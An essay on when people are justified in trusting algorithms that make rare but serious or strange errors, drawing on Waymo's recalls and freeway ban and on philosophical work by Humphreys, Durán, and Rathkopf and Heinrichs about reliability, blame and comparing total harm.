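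A car has no fear of crashing, so the third step needs a substitute. Engineers can program the car to slow down when its readings are doubtful, but this works only if the software detects that they are doubtful and responds strongly enough. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that Waymo's cars could detect standing water on faster roads and slow down, but fail to stop. A frightened person can become cautious without knowing what is wrong, though she may brake too hard or in the wrong place.

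An algorithm can have an advantage on the fourth step. Thousands of cars can run identical software, so each car's record is direct evidence about all the others, whereas a teenager only resembles other teenagers. But cars with identical software also share its faults. The flood recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that every one of them had the defect. A software update also makes the fleet's past record weaker evidence of how it will perform.

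*No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* proposes releasing self-driving cars under close watch, then withdrawing them or restricting where they drive if accidents become too frequent. This avoids part of the problem because it requires less trust at the start. Society treats human drivers similarly, usually taking away their licences only after a bad record. As with bootstrapping, though, the earliest users bear more of the risk.

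### What wide competence would have to show

Supporters of general-purpose AI can reply that the second step is becoming true. A label reader learned only from parcels, but a model trained on a large share of the world's text and pictures has encountered floods, police officers and foil. It may be able to explain why nobody should overtake a zigzagging patrol car even though no engineer wrote that rule. This is a serious reply, and it makes Sivak's picture of a machine with a fixed list of abilities look dated. But a model that can explain the right response may not be able to produce it from camera images in two seconds, and doing well on many tested subjects shows competence only in those subjects.

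Better evidence would come from comparing which problems are hard for people and which are hard for machines. Suppose testers give a system and a group of newly licensed drivers 20 real surprises that occurred after the system's training ended, and the system handles 18. How useful that score is for predicting how it will handle the next surprise depends on which two it failed. If most of the drivers also failed those two, human ideas of difficulty seem to apply to the system, and its success on a hard case is a reason to expect success on easier ones. If every driver handled them, human ideas of difficulty don't apply, and the 18 successes are a much poorer guide to the next surprise.

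The third step needs a different trial. Testers could withhold information the system needs, without triggering any of its listed warnings, and count how often it slows down or asks for help. For the fourth step, an operator would have to log the surprises each software version handled well, along with the failures.

In *Autonomous cars need common sense*, Raichelgauz, who runs the autonomous driving company Autobrains, wants developers to measure such judgement continuously during routine driving. For instance, they could check whether a car allows for pedestrians hidden behind a parked truck. He doesn't say how to calculate the measure. It would be useful because it would provide evidence long before a crash, but somebody would still have to think of each check.

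### Humphreys on rare, serious errors

A long record of success might seem to be enough to justify trusting an algorithm. According to reliabilism, as Beddor defines it, whether a belief is justified depends on whether it was reliably formed. On this view, people are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the process behind it is usually right, even if nobody can follow the steps.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys attacked this view in a 2020 talk, which *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) reconstructs. Humphreys imagined a man called Roger who says whether photographs show cubes. Roger is nearly always right, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. This error is too rare to change his success rate noticeably, but anyone who heard it would wonder whether he knows what a cube is and start to doubt his correct answers. Humphreys called such mistakes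 statistically insignificant but serious errors, and concluded that they can defeat a claim of reliability however rarely they occur.

It can be reasonable to let one error outweigh thousands of successes. Durán mentions a well-known classifier that told wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the background. Suppose a classifier has labelled 1,000 pictures correctly, and in all of them the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't. An assessor is 95% confident that it uses the animal's shape and 5% confident that it uses the snow. It then labels a husky in snow as a wolf. If a classifier that used shape would make this mistake on 0.1% of such pictures, and one that used snow would make it on 90%, her confidence in shape should fall from 95% to about 2%, even though the success rate has fallen only from 100% to 99.9%.

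The thousand successes don't help us decide between the two explanations, because both predicted them equally well. An error on a badly blurred picture would have helped little for the same reason. So a rare error matters most when it shows that the system has been succeeding by a method that will fail elsewhere.

Humphreys's word "serious" covers both absurd errors and harmful ones, but an error can be one without being the other. Calling a cube a hippopotamus is absurd but harmless. In Durán's main example, a face-recognition program identifies the wrong suspect, which is terrible for the suspect but may be an ordinary mistake between two similar faces. An absurd error is a reason to revise beliefs about how the system works, whereas a harmful but ordinary one is a reason to demand a lower error rate or a second check and needn't change anyone's view of how the system will handle surprises.

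### Durán's defence

Durán accepts that such errors are a real challenge but denies that a single one should always lead us to stop treating an algorithm as reliable. He defends computational reliabilism, which judges a process by three types of reliability indicator rather than by its success rate alone. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, validation and tests of robustness. The second is how well the developers have built scientific concepts and theories into the program. The third is social, and covers clinical trials, replication and debate among the people who use or study the results.

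When a serious error occurs, Durán first asks whether it was random. If the algorithm makes the same error in two independent runs under similar conditions, chance is a very unlikely explanation, so the fault is probably systematic. If the error was random, users can keep their view of the algorithm.

Rerunning the algorithm works for a stray hardware fault, but less well for a language model whose answers vary. To be 95% confident that a systematic flaw appears in fewer than 1% of runs, the user would need about 300 reruns without seeing it. A reviewer pointed out that a rerun is not always possible, as with Ariane 5. Durán replied that such a case calls for a better indicator.

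For systematic errors, his response depends on what was wrong with the indicator.

| Problem with the indicator | Durán's example | His response |
|---|---|---|
| It holds only in some conditions | A good face-recognition program meets surgical masks during the pandemic | Suspend trust until the old conditions return or developers extend the method |
| It was the wrong indicator | A program sorts faces into criminal and non-criminal with about 95% accuracy, but without any theory of crime | Revise the judgement, using the better indicator |
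| It was missing | NarxCare, a system that scores the risk of opioid misuse, flags a patient because her pets' prescriptions are in her name | Let the relevant community debate the output and, if necessary, override the earlier judgement |

Suspending trust in a system is often wiser than abandoning it. Durán compares such a system to eyesight, which people still trust in general even though it fails them in fog. His example is BenevolentAI's discovery that an arthritis drug could treat COVID-19. The drug also made some viral infections more likely, which is dangerous for patients with weak immune systems, but Durán sees no reason to stop trusting the system's results for everyone else. He also worries that Humphreys expects more certainty than any theory of knowledge can provide.

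### An error that no indicator covers

Before the first foil bag arrives, the sorting machine satisfies all three types of indicator. Its tested error rate is low, its designers used an accepted way of reading labels, and no customer or engineer has raised a doubt. The manager could apply Durán's rule for changed conditions, and suspend her trust in the machine for foil bags, only if she recognised the bags as a changed condition. Nobody at the depot knows that shiny packaging matters, whereas everyone knew when people had started wearing masks.

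Durán admits that missing indicators are hard to deal with because they involve ignorance, and that his conditions probably won't cover every case. For NarxCare, he proposes that doctors check a patient's medical history before acting on an alarming score. This is a good safeguard because a doctor could find the mistake without having thought about pets. But Durán doesn't want people to check every output, since that would defeat the purpose of the algorithm. If doctors check only flagged patients, they will miss those the system wrongly clears.

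Durán writes that NarxCare was reliable for all cases except this patient's, but anyone with a medicated pet was presumably at risk of the same mistake. If doctors catch such mistakes, it is the combination of algorithm and doctor that is reliable, so a clinic that used the scores without doctors to check them would not have the same reason to trust them.

Deciding when to end a suspension is also difficult. After the construction-zone incidents in May 2026, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until July, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* recounts, but the same problem led to California's ban in November. Durán's rule recommends pausing, as Waymo did in May, but it offers no test of whether a repair has restored the conditions for trust. The same difficulty may have arisen with school buses. Federal investigators are examining an update meant to stop the cars from passing buses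 with flashing red lights, because most of the violations under investigation came after it.

A suspension can also be too narrow. California still allowed Waymo to drive on surface streets, where its record was better. But The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two November recalls, one of which concerned intersections where police direct traffic. After a car followed an officer's directions, something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Keeping the cars off freeways may contain the problem if that crash and the freeway incident had separate causes, but not if both happened because the software is poor at interpreting officers' intentions.

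### Strange errors and blame

Rathkopf and Heinrichs develop Humphreys's point into the idea of a strange error. A strange error occurs when a change in the input that people can't notice or would consider irrelevant leads to a result they would find radically wrong if they knew the truth. In the most famous example, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, and a neural network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Unaltered photographs can also cause strange errors, and researchers have hand-picked a collection of ones that do.

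One explanation for strange errors is that what counts as similar differs between networks and people. A person who misidentifies an elephant might call it a hippopotamus, because the two look alike. A network can group the possibilities quite differently, so its second-best answer may be one that no person would consider. People therefore can't use what looks similar to them to predict the network's errors.

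Absurd errors can be hard to catch. A hippopotamus on a list of cubes is obvious, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs also imagine an AI that examines a patient with a brain tumour and diagnoses meningitis. That diagnosis looks plausible to anyone who doesn't already know about the tumour. A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question may not look absurd at all.

Engineers may cause harm through an algorithm's strange errors without being at fault. People are normally to blame only for consequences they knew about, or would have known about if they hadn't neglected to find out. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that no inquiry could currently reveal in advance what a strange error will be like, so engineers can't be blamed for failing to find out. They recommend compensating victims in ways that don't depend on finding a guilty party.

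They still hold engineers responsible for ordinary errors that careful analysis would have found, and for ignoring the known fact that strange errors happen. Anyone who conceals that fact from patients is also to blame if harm results. The duties not to ignore or conceal it probably matter most in practice. A hospital can't predict which diagnosis will be wrong, but it can decide in advance that no patient starts a dangerous treatment based on the AI's diagnosis alone. Once an error has occurred, similar errors are foreseeable. Closed lanes were a known problem for Waymo by May, so calling such an error unforeseeable in November would be a poor excuse.

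Humphreys suggested accepting only models whose answers are never further from the truth than an agreed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never exceed the limit, and that a strict limit might rule out accurate models in favour of less accurate ones whose mistakes merely look more human.

### Is total harm the fair comparison?

That second difficulty leads to the main objection to worrying about strange errors. People also fail in unforeseen ways, by falling asleep, panicking or misreading a scan late in a shift, and victims are no better off when the mistake is a familiar kind. On this view, algorithms and people should be compared by the total harm each causes.

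Rathkopf and Heinrichs give an example in which a cancer specialist gets 950 judgements in 1,000 right and an AI gets 990 right. The two disagree about whether a patient can have chemotherapy. If they make their mistakes independently, the AI is right in about 84% of such disagreements. Rathkopf and Heinrichs deny that this settles whose judgement is better justified, because the figures leave out what the errors are like. Comparing total harm accounts for part of what is left out. If each of the AI's ten errors did ten times as much damage as each of the specialist's 50, the AI would do twice as much harm overall. If the errors were equally damaging, the AI would do a fifth as much harm, and it would be hard to justify the specialist's 40 additional errors to the patients harmed on the grounds that those errors were understandable.

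The same reasoning favours Waymo on harms that can be measured over the miles its cars have driven. Even Raichelgauz, who insists that the cars still fail in ways no person would, accepts Waymo's claim that they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, even though the crash rate per mile was falling. Comparisons of crash totals must therefore account for how far people and machines drove.

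Some critics reject the comparison. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with as many deaths. But a drug trial compares patients who took the drug with patients who didn't, and some deaths among those who took it wouldn't be a reason to reject a drug that prevented many more. The analogy's stronger point is that pedestrians, unlike patients in a trial, don't give their consent. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) likewise argues that in some high-stakes uses, reliability doesn't supply the moral justification that a decision needs.

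A record of total harm can also leave out harm that hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in each flood, 1,000 human drivers each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of driving into deep water, while a fleet of 1,000 identical driverless cars has a 1 in 1,000 chance of all driving in because of a shared fault. The expected number of cars in the water is one per flood in both cases. More than five or six human drivers would almost never go in during the same flood, and rescue crews could probably manage that many. The fleet would usually have no cars in the water, but in about one flood in 1,000 it would have all 1,000 there at once. Anyone comparing the two after 20 floods would most likely conclude that the fleet was perfectly safe.

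So total harm is the right standard, but the harm observed so far is a less complete estimate of it for an algorithm than for people. Human drivers have shown over many decades, in every kind of weather, roughly how badly they can fail. An assessor can reasonably prefer the machine where its advantage is large and its worst shared failure is tolerable, as it may be for taxis on city streets. Where one shared fault could do more damage than years of ordinary mistakes, she needs evidence about that fault, or a guard against it, before she relies on the machine's good average.

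### How people respond to rare failures

People's trust may follow neither the success rate nor this kind of reasoning. Psychologists call the tendency to give up on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still does better than a person, algorithm aversion. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* remarks that people tend to remember recalls more than Waymo's safety statistics, though this is only a reporter's impression. Passengers' behaviour suggests the opposite, since Raichelgauz puts Waymo's traffic at hundreds of thousands of rides a week in a year of recalls and bad publicity. But passengers chose the service, so they may have trusted it more than other people from the start, and some may have used it because it was cheap or convenient.

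Officials imposed the freeway ban after construction-zone incidents that, according to Waymo, involved no collisions or injuries. The ban needn't be a case of algorithm aversion, because an error that recurs after a repair is evidence that the company has misunderstood the cause, and the next one could injure workers in a closed lane.

To tell aversion from sound judgement, an experiment would have to vary the kind of error while keeping the error rate constant. Participants could watch two systems that each fail on 1 case in 100, one by confusing similar things and the other by making absurd mistakes. They would then choose between each system and a less accurate person, once for familiar cases and once for new ones. Participants who avoided both systems on familiar cases would be showing aversion, because both systems have a better record than the person on those cases. On new cases, it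 could be sensible to avoid the system that makes absurd mistakes, for the same reason as in the husky example.
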